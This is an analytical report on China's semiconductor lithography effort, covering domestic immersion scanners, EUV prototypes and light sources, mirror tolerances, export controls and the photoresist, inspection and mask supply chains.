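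### Why factories stayed away, and what has changed

Chinese chipmakers had good reasons to avoid domestic scanners. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that academics rather than industrial engineers had verified the machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to switch one on. That is an exaggeration, but another executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's factory.

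A small loss of yield can cost more than the scanner. Suppose a Chinese scanner performs a million wafer exposures a year, and each ruins 1% more of the wafer's chips than an ASML scanner would. If a finished wafer sells for $3,000, the extra losses come to about $30 million a year. If the ASML scanner costs $70 million, a factory that got the Chinese one for free would still be worse off within two and a half years.

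The calculation changes if the factory can't buy the ASML machine. Suppose each wafer needs ten exposures on an immersion scanner. The Chinese machine then supports 100,000 wafers a year, and the extra losses reduce their value from $300 million to about $270 million. A factory with other equipment sitting idle for lack of lithography would willingly accept that loss. It would be just as willing if it could still buy ASML's machines but expected to lose access soon, because testing the Chinese machine takes years and has to start before the shortage.

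CXMT may have the strongest commercial reason to try domestic scanners. Contract memory prices rose by 93–98% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce projected another 58–63% for the second, which would roughly triple prices over the two quarters. Tom's Hardware puts CXMT's planned capacity at about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and argues that scanners limit its further growth more than factory space does. It concludes that even a scanner with worse overlay and throughput would be worth having.

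State pressure adds to these incentives. Nikkei Asia reports that Beijing's development plan calls for a fully domestic supply chain for chip equipment, and that SMIC and CXMT have kept testing other kinds of Chinese equipment despite significant yield losses. An engineer at Naura, China's largest equipment maker, said that factories share the data and settings from their foreign machines to help local suppliers tune their own. That help would be particularly valuable for a scanner, because it would show Aishengna what its machine has to match. The same policy helped Chinese makers of etching and deposition equipment win customers who had bought American tools.

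JP Morgan analysts doubted the significance of the July news. In a note quoted in The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), they wrote that building a few machines doesn't show that factories can use them for volume production, which depends on yield, accuracy, speed and long-term reliability. The output is also small for "mass production", the phrase both original reports used. ASML sold 131 immersion machines in 2025, so five would be less than 4% of its annual output. The 20 planned for 2027 would be about 12% of the roughly 170 that ASML intends to build that year.

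虎嗅网 accepts that the Chinese machine trails ASML's in performance and reliability, but says scanners improve only once they are on real production lines. It therefore sees the first five as important mainly because factories are willing to test them at all. JP Morgan was advising investors on ASML's earnings over the next few years, and five machines are negligible for that purpose. JP Morgan's objection does not settle whether customers will tolerate the machines long enough for Aishengna to fix their faults.

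Chinese chipmakers have more reason to use domestic scanners than at any time since SMEE's founding, but ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so most factories there can still get a better machine. A state-owned or state-backed chipmaker may also accept a domestic scanner to satisfy officials, then leave it idle or use it only on test wafers. Even 20 machines delivered on schedule in 2027 could therefore reflect political orders more than satisfied customers. Better evidence would be a factory that uses the machines to make chips for sale and then orders more while it can still buy from ASML.

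## How close is China to a working EUV machine?

China reportedly has one prototype that produces EUV light. Its builders finished it in early 2025, and nobody has reported that it has made a working chip. The Chinese light sources with published figures are much weaker than ASML's, and the prototype's mirrors reportedly fall well short of those Zeiss makes for ASML.

### From tin droplet to wafer

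An EUV machine makes its light from droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometers wide, which fly through a vacuum vessel. A laser hits about 50,000 of them every second. In ASML's machines, a weak pulse flattens the droplet, then a much stronger one turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that electrons break away from their atoms. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) gives the temperature as 200,000°C. Tin plasma this hot emits strongly at a wavelength of 13.5 nm.

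The light leaves the plasma in all directions. A bowl-shaped mirror, the collector, gathers part of it and focuses it on a small opening called the intermediate focus, where the light source ends and the scanner begins. Manufacturers normally state a source's power as the power that reaches this opening. The collector sits close to the exploding tin, so hydrogen gas flows past it to carry debris away.

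Beyond the opening, several mirrors shape the light into a narrow slit and direct it at the mask. The mask is also a mirror, with absorbing material wherever the pattern should be dark. Six more mirrors shrink the image to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer.

A plain polished surface reflects almost no EUV light that hits it head-on. Manufacturers therefore make EUV mirrors by stacking dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Each pair of layers is about 7 nm thick, or half the wavelength, so the faint reflections from all the pairs reinforce one another. Even a good mirror absorbs about 30% of the light.

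These losses multiply. If the light reflects ten times between the intermediate focus and the wafer, which is about right for a standard machine, the share that arrives is

0.7¹⁰ = 0.028

A 250 W source then delivers about 7 W to the wafer, before subtracting the light that the mask's pattern absorbs. With slightly worse mirrors, at 65% reflectivity, only 1.3% of the light would arrive, and the 250 W source would deliver only as much as a 119 W source does with the better mirrors.

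The source's power determines how long each exposure takes:

seconds per wafer = handling time + (energy needed from the source ÷ source power)

ASML says a 250 W source supported production at 125 wafers an hour in 2018, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026). At that rate, each wafer took 28.8 seconds. If the machine spent 12 of those seconds moving and swapping wafers, the exposure took 16.8 seconds and used 4,200 joules from the source. With the same mirrors and resist, a 100 W source would expose about 67 wafers an hour and a 15 W source about 12. Making chips with 15 EUV layers requires exposing each wafer 15 times, so a machine with a 15 W source running nonstop would complete about 20 wafers a day.

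### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters revealed the prototype in December 2025, relying mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project. They said former ASML engineers had built it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. The team first tried to match the size of an ASML machine, which is about as big as a school bus. When that failed, they made theirs many times larger to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. At the time of the report, it was generating EUV light but had not produced working chips.

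The government aims to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. A few functioning test chips would meet that target, so neither date refers to volume production. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines produced the first commercial chips 18 years later, in 2019. That period isn't directly comparable with China's three to five years, because commercial production is a much later stage than working test chips.

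Many of the prototype's parts are foreign. The team salvages components from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers through second-hand markets, sometimes using intermediary companies to hide the buyer. Two sources said the machine also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was unaware of such reports. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus.

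Salvaged parts may be enough for one prototype, but they can't supply a production line for scanners. Even after the prototype prints a working chip, China would need domestic versions of the parts it now buys second-hand, and those parts would have to perform equally well in every scanner.

The government runs the project. Huawei coordinates the companies and state research institutes involved, which together have assigned thousands of engineers to it. Some recruits from ASML work under false names. In 2019, China began a campaign to hire semiconductor experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000.

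According to Asia Times (2025), Chinese media had reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine in Dongguan, a city next to Shenzhen. They said Harbin Institute of Technology was responsible for the light source, an optics institute in Changchun for the mirrors, and SMEE for assembling the machine. The date and Changchun's role match Reuters' account, but Reuters mentions neither Harbin nor SMEE, so it is unclear what kind of light source the prototype uses. The light source's power is also unknown, so outsiders can't estimate the machine's throughput. The state newspaper Global Times criticized Reuters for relying on anonymous sources but, as Asia Times notes, didn't deny that the laboratory exists.

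The Dutch trade editor van Gerven, in *China's EUV "breakthrough"* (2025), considered "prototype" a generous name for a factory-sized machine that emits EUV light. A scanner must also move its mask and wafer in step and align each layer with the last, and Reuters' sources didn't mention any printed pattern. But one of them described more than a light source, saying that the Changchun institute had managed to feed the light into the prototype's optical system and that this made the machine operational.

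Chinese claims about lithography are often exaggerated. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that local governments, universities and companies announce advances to win funding and recognition from Beijing. That explanation fits the Shenzhen project poorly, because its managers have tried to keep it secret. But insiders can still overrate their own work, and no outside engineer has described seeing the machine.

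Little news of the prototype has emerged since. In August 2026 Tom's Hardware still described it as a prototype with no chips.

### Langdao's light source

Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup, exhibited an EUV light source in October 2026. It came out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its product page lists a source with an output above 15 W, a 1,000 W laser and more than 100 hours of continuous operation. EconoTimes couldn't confirm that this was the model on display.

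Fifteen watts is one seventeenth of the source power ASML used for volume production in 2018. ASML's sources now deliver close to 600 W, according to Asia Times, and the company demonstrated 1,000 W in April 2025.

The real gap may be larger, because Langdao doesn't state where it measured the output. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports that the source converts more than 2% of the laser's energy into EUV light. At 2%, the 1,000 W laser would produce 20 W at the plasma. A collector that caught all of that light and reflected 70% of it would pass on 14 W. An output of 15 W at the intermediate focus would therefore require a higher conversion rate or an implausibly good collector.

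A comparison with the Japanese laser maker Gigaphoton also suggests that Langdao probably measured its 15 W near the plasma. Gigaphoton's *High-power LPP-EUV source for semiconductor HVM* (2022) describes a laser of more than 25 kW and an EUV output just under 300 W for short periods. That output is about 1.2% of the laser's power, compared with 1.5% for Langdao if its 15 W were also measured at the end of the source. If 5.5% of the energy from Gigaphoton's laser became EUV light, about 22% of that light reached the end of the source. The same share of Langdao's 15 W would be a little over 3 W, enough for about three wafers an hour.

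One hundred hours is also too short to show that the source is durable. Gigaphoton, which already had decades of experience with lasers for chipmaking, found that its collector lost up to 0.15% of its reflectivity per billion pulses in tests at about 125 W. At 50,000 pulses a second, a billion pulses take about five and a half hours, so the loss would be less than 3% after 100 hours but as much as 18% after a month of continuous use.

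Exhibition staff said that 90% of Langdao's system was domestic and that mass production was three to five years away. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) identifies output power and long-term stability as the main engineering problems. According to HardverFokusz.hu, Langdao is developing a more powerful model that has passed proof of principle. The current model could still be useful for inspecting masks or testing resists, because these tasks need far less light than exposing wafers.

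Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, that the Korean company Esol could truthfully describe its own source for inspection equipment in the same terms, as a new method that had successfully printed a pattern. He said this would mean little for commercial chipmaking. He suspected that China publicizes such prototypes partly to persuade the United States that export restrictions are pointless.

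### Other ways to make EUV light

ASML uses carbon dioxide lasers, which emit infrared light with a wavelength of about 10 micrometers. A group at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics is trying 1-micrometer solid-state lasers, which are more compact and turn more of their electricity into light. *1 μm 激光激发固体 Sn 靶等离子体 EUV 辐射特性实验研究* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) reports converting 3.42% of the laser's energy into EUV light, and found that this share depended strongly on the intensity of the focused laser.

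Asia Times puts the commercial standard for converting laser energy into EUV light at 5.5%, so a machine with the Shanghai group's efficiency would need a laser 1.6 times as powerful to produce the same amount. The group did slightly better than a Dutch research center, which reached 3.2% in a comparable experiment in 2019. The Shanghai group thinks 6% is possible in theory.

zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the Chinese business site TMTPost, called this work a major breakthrough. The experiment was much simpler than a production source, however. Asia Times writes that the laser hit tin droplets, but the paper's title and abstract describe a solid tin target. A solid target is easier to hit and throws off more debris, whereas a production source has to hit a new droplet every 20 microseconds. The laser's strongest pulses carried 600 millijoules. At 50,000 pulses a second, they would require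 an average power of 30 kW, and the group's main result is an efficiency, not a sustained output.

Lin Nan, who returned to China from ASML in 2021, led the group. Reuters describes him as ASML's former head of light source technology, and Asia Times as a scientist in ASML's research division. His team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. He moved to Beihang University in October 2025, and no public evidence connects him to the Shenzhen laboratory.

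Zhao Yongpeng's team at Harbin Institute of Technology vaporizes tin with a laser, then heats the vapor into plasma with a high-voltage electric discharge. Chinese media put the output at around 100 W, according to Asia Times, but they don't appear to have said where the team measured it or how long the light source ran. Some analysts doubt that this method can reach much higher power.

Discharge sources can be inefficient. Another Chinese group, 王均武, 玄洪文 and colleagues, built one and simulated its performance in *激光诱导放电等离子体极紫外光源的研究* (2024). At 15,000 volts, the simulated source converted 0.23% of the energy into EUV light, less than a tenth of what the Shanghai group measured with its laser. At 0.23%, producing 100 W of EUV light would take about 43 kW of input power. Harbin's source may be more efficient. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* partly accepts the popular claim that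 discharge sources are simpler, smaller and cheaper than ASML's, but considers them cost-effective for inspection and much less so for lithography.

Tsinghua University is working on an EUV light source that doesn't use tin. In its method, steady-state microbunching, electrons travel around a ring and a laser squeezes them into slices thinner than the wavelength of the light they are meant to emit. Electrons packed this closely emit in step, so the power of the light rises with the square of their number, rather than in direct proportion to it as it would if they were spread at random. Tsinghua set up a team to develop the source in 2017. According to the conference abstract *Steady state microbunching high power light source* (2025), the team was still working on the proof of principle in September 2025.

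XLight, an American company, also wants to use a particle accelerator to make EUV light, in its case with a free-electron laser. It aims to have a prototype by 2028, according to van Gerven's *XLight secures $40M to develop EUV light source* (2025). Van Gerven later reported that the US Commerce Department had agreed to invest up to $150 million in the company. An accelerator could be powerful enough to supply several scanners at once, but a single fault would then stop all of them. A Chinese manufacturer that used one would also still need mirrors, stages and sensors.

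The High Energy Photon Source in Beijing is a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator, built for research. Some articles wrongly presented it as an EUV source with a thousand times the power of an ASML machine. TechInsights considers synchrotrons impractical for manufacturing.

The table converts power into throughput using the formula above. It assumes that the developer measured power at the intermediate focus and that the scanner's mirrors match ASML's, so the Chinese figures are upper estimates.

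| Source | Best reported result | Who reported it | Wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2018 | 250 W | ASML | 125 |
| ASML, current | close to 600 W | Asia Times | 220 (ASML's rating for the NXE:3800E) |
| Harbin, discharge | about 100 W | Chinese media | about 67 |
| Langdao, laser and tin | above 15 W | the company | about 12 |
| Shanghai, solid-state laser | 3.42% conversion | the researchers | no power reported |
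| Tsinghua, accelerator | proof of principle under way | the researchers | none yet |
| Shenzhen prototype | EUV light, no working chips | anonymous sources | unknown |

### Mirrors

More power can compensate for mirrors that absorb too much light, but not for mirrors with the wrong shape. A common rule in optics says that an image stays nearly as sharp as theory allows if errors in the light wave average less than a fourteenth of the wavelength. For EUV that is just under 1 nm. A bump on a mirror counts twice, because the light travels the extra distance on the way in and again on the way out. If six projection mirrors share the allowance equally and their errors are independent, each can have an average surface error of

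0.96 nm ÷ (2 × √6) = 0.2 nm

This is about the width of an atom, and lithography needs a tighter tolerance than the rule requires because the image must also land in the right place. *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026) compares ASML's mirrors to a surface the size of Germany on which nothing deviates by more than a tenth of a millimeter.

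The coating has to be just as regular. If the layers are slightly too thick, the mirror reflects best at a slightly longer wavelength. All the mirrors must reflect best at the same wavelength, or each will absorb part of the light the previous one reflected.

The two people who described the prototype to Reuters said it falls short mainly because optics like Zeiss's are hard to obtain. The best Chinese result comes from the Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics, which, according to one of them, got EUV light through the prototype's optical system in early 2025. The same person said the optics still needed significant refinement. No figures for the mirrors' reflectivity or surface error are public, and light can pass through a system that is far too inaccurate to print a chip.

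In March 2025 the institute was offering lithography researchers with doctorates "uncapped" salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan ($560,000). These offers may attract researchers, but mirrors are slow to improve. Zeiss takes months to make one. If a Chinese team needed six months to make and test a set, it could try only about ten successive versions between early 2025 and 2030. Working on several sets in parallel would allow more versions, but the team would have to start some before it had learned from the others.

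### Making the parts work together

A light source and a set of mirrors may each pass their own tests and still fail together, because light from the source heats the mirrors. The first mirror after the intermediate focus absorbs about 30% of the light, which is less than 5 W with a 15 W source but about 180 W with a 600 W source. The mirror sits in a vacuum, so there is no air to cool it. The heat makes it expand and bend, which distorts the image. A team with a weak source won't encounter this problem until it raises the source's power.

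Other parts interact in similar ways. The mask accelerates sharply during each scan, and its vibrations must not reach the mirrors. Tin and resist vapors can settle on the mirrors and reduce their reflectivity. Gilli and colleagues regard these interactions, more than any single component, as the central difficulty of building an EUV machine. They count about 700,000 parts in a machine, including those inside its subsystems.

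Reliability also falls as a machine becomes more complex. If a scanner has 20 subsystems that must all work at once, and each is available 99% of the time, the whole machine is available 82% of the time. At 95% each, the figure falls to 36%. These figures assume that the subsystems fail independently, but in practice a failure in one often damages another.

No public evidence shows how well the Shenzhen team has handled integration. Relevant evidence would include how long the prototype runs between failures and how closely it can align two layers. China also has less experience to draw on than ASML had. ASML had sold DUV scanners for years before it made an EUV machine work, while SMEE and Aishengna are still learning to make immersion DUV machines that factories will accept.

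### Has an ASML machine reached China?

In spring 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of its EUV machines might be in China. *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*, a June Bloomberg article by Hawkins and Leonard, cites people familiar with the conversations. ASML denied ever sending an EUV machine to China, or any parts or equipment "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine."

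ASML had already circulated a document in Washington that listed 314 EUV machines in operation and 26 decommissioned ones, none of them in China. The company said in the document that it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection or behaves abnormally, and that customers can't move one without its help. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) adds that a machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing.

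Senior US officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could go into one. They said the evidence was too sensitive to show and wouldn't say whether they had any sign of a complete machine. ASML denied the shipments. The Dutch trade minister said his government had taken no action over the allegations.

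ASML's argument is convincing for machines in operation, because both ASML and a customer such as TSMC would notice a missing scanner. It is weaker for the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably no longer send ASML data. Someone could also have taken one apart and sold the pieces. Reuters' account of graduates dismantling EUV components suggests that at least some parts have reached China. This is compatible with ASML's denial if the parts came through second-hand dealers or suppliers, since ASML denies only shipping them itself.

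Masahiro Wakasugi, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, suggested that the American concern may reflect Chinese engineers' progress, not a breach of export controls. US officials have raised such suspicions before without producing evidence, according to Gore-Langton. Based on public information, it is unlikely that a complete ASML EUV machine is in China, but fairly likely that some EUV parts are.

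If China could keep a complete smuggled ASML machine running, that one machine could expose enough wafers for the AI chips Huawei wanted to make in 2026. At 125 wafers an hour for 70% of the year, it could expose 15 layers on about 51,000 wafers, and Huawei's chips would need 23,000 to 46,000. But ASML's customers rely on its engineers, spare parts and software to reach such figures, and a smuggled machine would come without them.

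### What a machine or an engineer can teach

Gilli and colleagues argue that having an EUV machine would give engineers only part of the knowledge they need to copy it. They could study its components and some of the choices behind its design, but they couldn't see why ASML rejected other designs, how its suppliers make their parts or how its staff diagnose faults. Much of this knowledge exists only as experience spread among people at many companies.

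Servicing an ASML machine takes hands-on knowledge that a blueprint doesn't provide. A customer-support engineer trains for almost a year in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before working on a machine alone. One engineer noticed by touch that a cooling hose was slightly distorted and prevented a leak that would have stopped the machine.

The history of DUV machines supports the argument. China has hundreds of immersion scanners, but its companies still haven't matched the ones ASML sold in the late 2000s. But factories that could buy from ASML had little use for a copy. The incentive to copy EUV machines is much stronger because China can't buy them.

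The Shenzhen prototype is a better test, and its results are mixed. Reuters' sources said that reverse engineering would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML employees. A group of recruits can also understand more of the machine than any one of them could alone. They evidently brought enough knowledge to produce EUV light within about six years of when recruitment began. But the machine reportedly lags most in its mirrors, which Zeiss makes for ASML. An ASML engineer may know how accurate a mirror must be without knowing how to polish one. Gilli and colleagues' argument would predict this pattern.

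Skeptics may underestimate how much time a follower can save. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works for SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China has the advantage of knowing that commercial EUV exists. ASML had to find out whether a laser or an electrical discharge made the better light source, and how to keep tin off the collector mirror. A Chinese team can start from ASML's answers, which saves years of work on designs that fail, but it still needs the skill to build the machine.

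They also set a demanding standard for success, asking whether China could reproduce the technology "at competitive performance and scale". ASML's customers wouldn't accept a scanner that exposed 30 wafers an hour and was out of service half the time. But ten such scanners could expose 15 layers on about 88,000 wafers a year, and a government that can't buy anything better might accept the cost. The Chinese machine has yet to make a working chip, so it is far from meeting even this lower standard.

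Gilli and colleagues recommend that Western governments try to keep experienced engineers from moving to China and encourage China to waste effort on copying machines it can't reproduce. These recommendations conflict, because those engineers make copying productive. Gilli and colleagues think China's most rational choice is to invest in new technologies where nobody has a lead yet, such as Tsinghua's accelerator. China would then avoid competing with ASML's long experience with tin plasma, but it would still need accurate mirrors and years of testing to make a new source work with the rest of a scanner.

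## What else must a chip factory have besides lithography machines?

A chip factory also needs photoresist, masks, software, experienced engineers and many machines that coat, etch, measure and inspect wafers. China makes a growing share of the etching and deposition machines. For 7 nm chips, it depends most on foreign suppliers for photoresist, the machines that apply and develop it, and inspection equipment. EUV would add several more dependencies, mostly on Japanese companies.

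Lithography made up only about a fifth of the cost of a 14 nm wafer, an early 2023 estimate suggests. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions* estimated that doubling lithography costs would make each wafer about 19% more expensive. From 2020 through 2025, China imported more than $42 billion worth of chipmaking tools from Japan and roughly $35 billion worth from the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. Few of the Japanese tools were immersion scanners.

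### The main inputs

The equipment figures in the table are shares of 2025 spending and come from *China Semicap* (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), a report by the brokerage Bernstein. The resist share is an industry association's figure, which the Chinese brokerage 方正证券 (Founder Securities) cited in *光刻材料全链条国产提速* in July 2026.

Companies rarely publish qualification times, so the last column gives rough estimates for a product that already works in its maker's laboratory. The estimates assume that a factory requires at least two production runs, each taking nearly five months at 7 nm, before it approves anything that affects the wafer.

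| Input | What it does | Main foreign suppliers | China's domestic share | Export controls | Time to qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photoresist for 193 nm light | Records the pattern | JSR, TOK, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm, DuPont | Under 1% | Japanese licenses, reportedly slower since late 2025 | 1–2 years per product |
| Coater-developers | Apply, bake and develop the resist | Tokyo Electron | Low single digits | Japan licenses EUV models | 1–2 years |
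| Masks | Carry the pattern for each layer | Most leading chipmakers make their own | No reliable figure | Few on DUV masks | About 1 year |
| Mask blanks | Unpatterned plates for masks | Hoya, Shin-Etsu, AGC | No reliable figure | EUV blanks need licenses | About 1 year |
| Mask writers | Draw the pattern on the blank | NuFlare, IMS | No reliable figure | Advanced models need licenses | 1–2 years |
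| Overlay metrology | Measures alignment between layers | KLA, ASML | 10%, including inspection | US ban for advanced factories | Under 1 year |
| Defect inspection | Finds particles and faulty patterns | KLA | 10%, including metrology | US ban for advanced factories | Under 1 year |
| Etching | Carves the pattern into the film | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | 31% (dry etching) | US ban for advanced factories | About 1 year |
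| Deposition | Adds thin films | Applied Materials, Lam Research, ASM International | 27% | US ban for advanced factories, Japanese licenses for some types | About 1 year |
| Design and mask-correction software | Lays out the chip and adjusts the masks | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | No reliable figure | US controls on some advanced uses | 1 year or more |
| Process engineers | Make all the steps work together | Recruits from TSMC and Samsung | Not applicable | Americans need a license to help advanced factories | Years |

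### What the domestic shares measure

Estimates of the domestic share of China's chipmaking equipment range from 21% to 35%. Lin and colleagues put it at 21% of spending in 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. The research firm MIR also estimates 21%, according to *国产化率四年翻倍* by the Chinese technology outlet 芯智讯 (2026), and Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2%. The China Semiconductor Industry Association estimates 35% overall, with more than 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

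The Korean article *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026) explains that the 35% is a share of the machines installed in factories, whereas a figure of about 23% is a share of the money spent that year. The 35% more plausibly counts machines installed during the year than every machine in every factory, because it was only 25% in 2024. If factories had enlarged their fleets by a fifth in 2025, 85% of the new machines would have had to be Chinese to raise the share of all machines to 35%. If the 35% does count only the year's installations, the two figures imply that the average Chinese machine cost a little over half as much as the average foreign one.

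The 18% for lithography is misleading. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts Chinese companies' share of the world market in 2025 at 10.2% for etching and cleaning tools, 9.8% for deposition and 0.2% for lithography. China buys about 37% of the world's chipmaking equipment. If that share were the same for every type of tool, and Chinese toolmakers sold only at home, they would have 28%, 26% and 0.5% of the Chinese market. The first two are close to Bernstein's figures, but the third is far below the association's 18%, which must therefore measure something else. Tom's Hardware says most of that 18% consists of machines for older chips and packaging.

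### Photoresist

Light releases acid from an additive in the resist, and during a bake each acid molecule makes many sites on the resist's polymer soluble. A second additive, called a quencher, neutralizes stray acid before it spreads into unexposed areas. When lines are only 40 nm wide, a slight impurity or a difference between batches of resist can change their width. Factories therefore tune their exposures and etches to a particular resist and must retune them if they replace it. A Chinese review, *Progress and Challenges of Lithographic Materials for Multi-patterning Process*, says that multi-patterning places higher demands on these materials.

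Resists are named after the laser used to expose them. KrF resists are made for 248 nm light, and ArF resists for the 193 nm light used in both dry and immersion scanners. An immersion resist must also repel water and not leach acid into it, so an ArF resist that works well in a dry scanner may fail in an immersion scanner.

The widely repeated figure of under 1% for the domestic share covers ArF resists as a whole. 方正证券 and Tang (2026), in *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China’s First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant*, both give this figure without separating dry from immersion resists. 方正证券 says that a 7 nm process can have more than 35 immersion layers, and that DRAM makers use dry and immersion ArF on about the same number of layers. If immersion resist makes up at least half of the ArF market, the domestic share of immersion resist must be under 2%. For KrF, the two sources put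 the domestic share at about 3% and 3–5%.

These shares probably don't reflect progress made in 2026. Dinglong, a chemical company in Hubei province, opened a plant in March that can make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year. In June it told investors that it had delivered several hundred gallons of immersion ArF and KrF resist to two leading chipmakers, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 in *龙头企业光刻胶获近千加仑新增订单*. Dinglong said the chipmakers were using the resist on volume production lines and had ordered nearly 1,000 gallons more. Four of its ArF resists had bulk orders.

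If each coating takes 2 milliliters, a thousand gallons of resist would cover 1.9 million layers, or all 35 immersion layers on 54,000 wafers. Huawei's planned AI chips for 2026 need 23,000 to 46,000 wafers. But the order includes KrF resist, and Dinglong hasn't disclosed which layers or chips its customers use its resists for. They would probably start with less critical layers, as they would with a new scanner.

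For other suppliers, getting customers' approval has been harder than building capacity. Nata Opto-electronic announced its first ArF resist, a dry one, in December 2018 and said it matched foreign products, according to 中国电子报 (2019), a Chinese trade newspaper. By August 2026 Nata had six ArF resists on sale but still wasn't using all of its 50-tonne capacity (第一财经's *南大光电：ArF光刻胶有六款产品通过客户验证并实现销售，目前50吨产能尚未满产* (2026)). Suzhou Ruihong was shipping ArF resist only in small batches, according to its annual report (瑞红苏州 2026). Xuzhou B&C, which received 300 million yuan from Huawei's investment arm in 2021, aims to mass-produce advanced resists within five years, according to TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026). Dinglong has been faster. It won ArF and KrF orders from two factories in December 2024 (TrendForce's *China’s Photoresist* (2024))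 and reported use on volume lines about 18 months later.

Japanese companies hold 76% of China's resist market, according to 中财网's *光刻胶国产替代加速 ArF验证突破引爆供应链重构* (2026). It also reports that since late 2025 Japan has reviewed exports of ArF and EUV resist case by case, which can take up to 90 days. A July 2026 commentary on the Taiwanese site 蕃新聞, *大陸不是南韓*, makes the same claim and adds that new Chinese orders for ArF resist fell almost to zero between January and May. A separate rumor that four Japanese suppliers had stopped taking any Chinese orders came from social media accounts, according to the commentary, and none of the four had confirmed it.

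Customs data can't settle the matter because the resist category must include products other than chip resist, such as resist for displays. The commentary cites 21,100 tonnes of resist imports from Japan in those five months, slightly more than in the same period a year earlier. Japan's share of the Chinese chip-resist market was worth about 4.3 billion yuan in 2024. Spread over a year of imports at the five-month rate, that comes to about $12 per kilogram, which is far too cheap for chip resist.

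Slower licensing is plausible, but a near-total halt in ArF orders is implausible. Chip resist usually keeps for less than a year, so factories can't stockpile much of it. If orders had nearly stopped in January, Chinese chipmakers should have been running short by autumn, yet SMIC reported record revenue for the third quarter. An actual cut-off would be one of the quickest ways to disrupt Chinese chip production, because it would affect every ASML scanner already in the country. SemiAnalysis noted in 2023 that the planned American, Dutch and Japanese controls didn't cover resist.

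### Coating, measuring and inspecting

A coater-developer connects directly to the scanner and must match its speed of around 300 wafers an hour. It must bake each wafer at a nearly uniform temperature, because heat determines how far the acid in the photoresist spreads and therefore how wide the lines are. Tokyo Electron makes most of the world's coater-developers, and the main Chinese maker is Kingsemi. According to Lin and colleagues, Chinese suppliers made little progress in this segment in 2025. China's reliance on Japanese machines hasn't caused a shortage, because Japan's export controls target the EUV models.

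Inspection already causes more trouble, because American companies dominate the supply of inspection equipment and can't supply or service advanced Chinese factories. At 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a wafer carries about 140 defects that can each ruin a chip. Engineers have to find enough of them, early enough, to trace the cause. If they miss a fault in an early step and find it only when testing finished chips, nearly five months will have passed, and a factory starting 10,000 wafers a month will have put almost 50,000 through the faulty step.

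A chip factory also needs metrology machines to measure overlay, the alignment between a chip's layers. After exposing a batch, the factory measures a few wafers and uses the result to correct the scanner for the next batch. If the measurement is off by 1 nm, the correction adds 1 nm of overlay error, a fifth of the allowance for cutting 10 nm lines.

Chinese makers of metrology and inspection tools sold 63% more in 2025, but this raised their market share to only 10%. Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* says high-end metrology still depends on imports. A new metrology machine should be quicker to qualify than an etcher, because a factory can measure the same wafers on the old and new machines and compare the results.

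### Masks and software

The scanner copies a mask defect into every field on the wafer, so it can ruin far more chips than a speck on the wafer itself. A field holds two of the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies, so one fatal mask defect would ruin half the dies on every wafer. Only one of the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² dies fits in a field, so the same defect would ruin them all. A chip with 82 exposures needs about 82 masks, all free of such defects.

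SMIC has its own mask shop, so it doesn't have to send Huawei's designs abroad. It still needs mask blanks, and an electron-beam writer to draw the finest patterns. These are a less urgent problem than resist, because a finished mask can print many thousands of wafers and a mask writer lasts for years. A sudden ban on them would mainly delay new chip designs. SemiAnalysis noted in 2023 that the planned three-country agreement left out mask tools as well.

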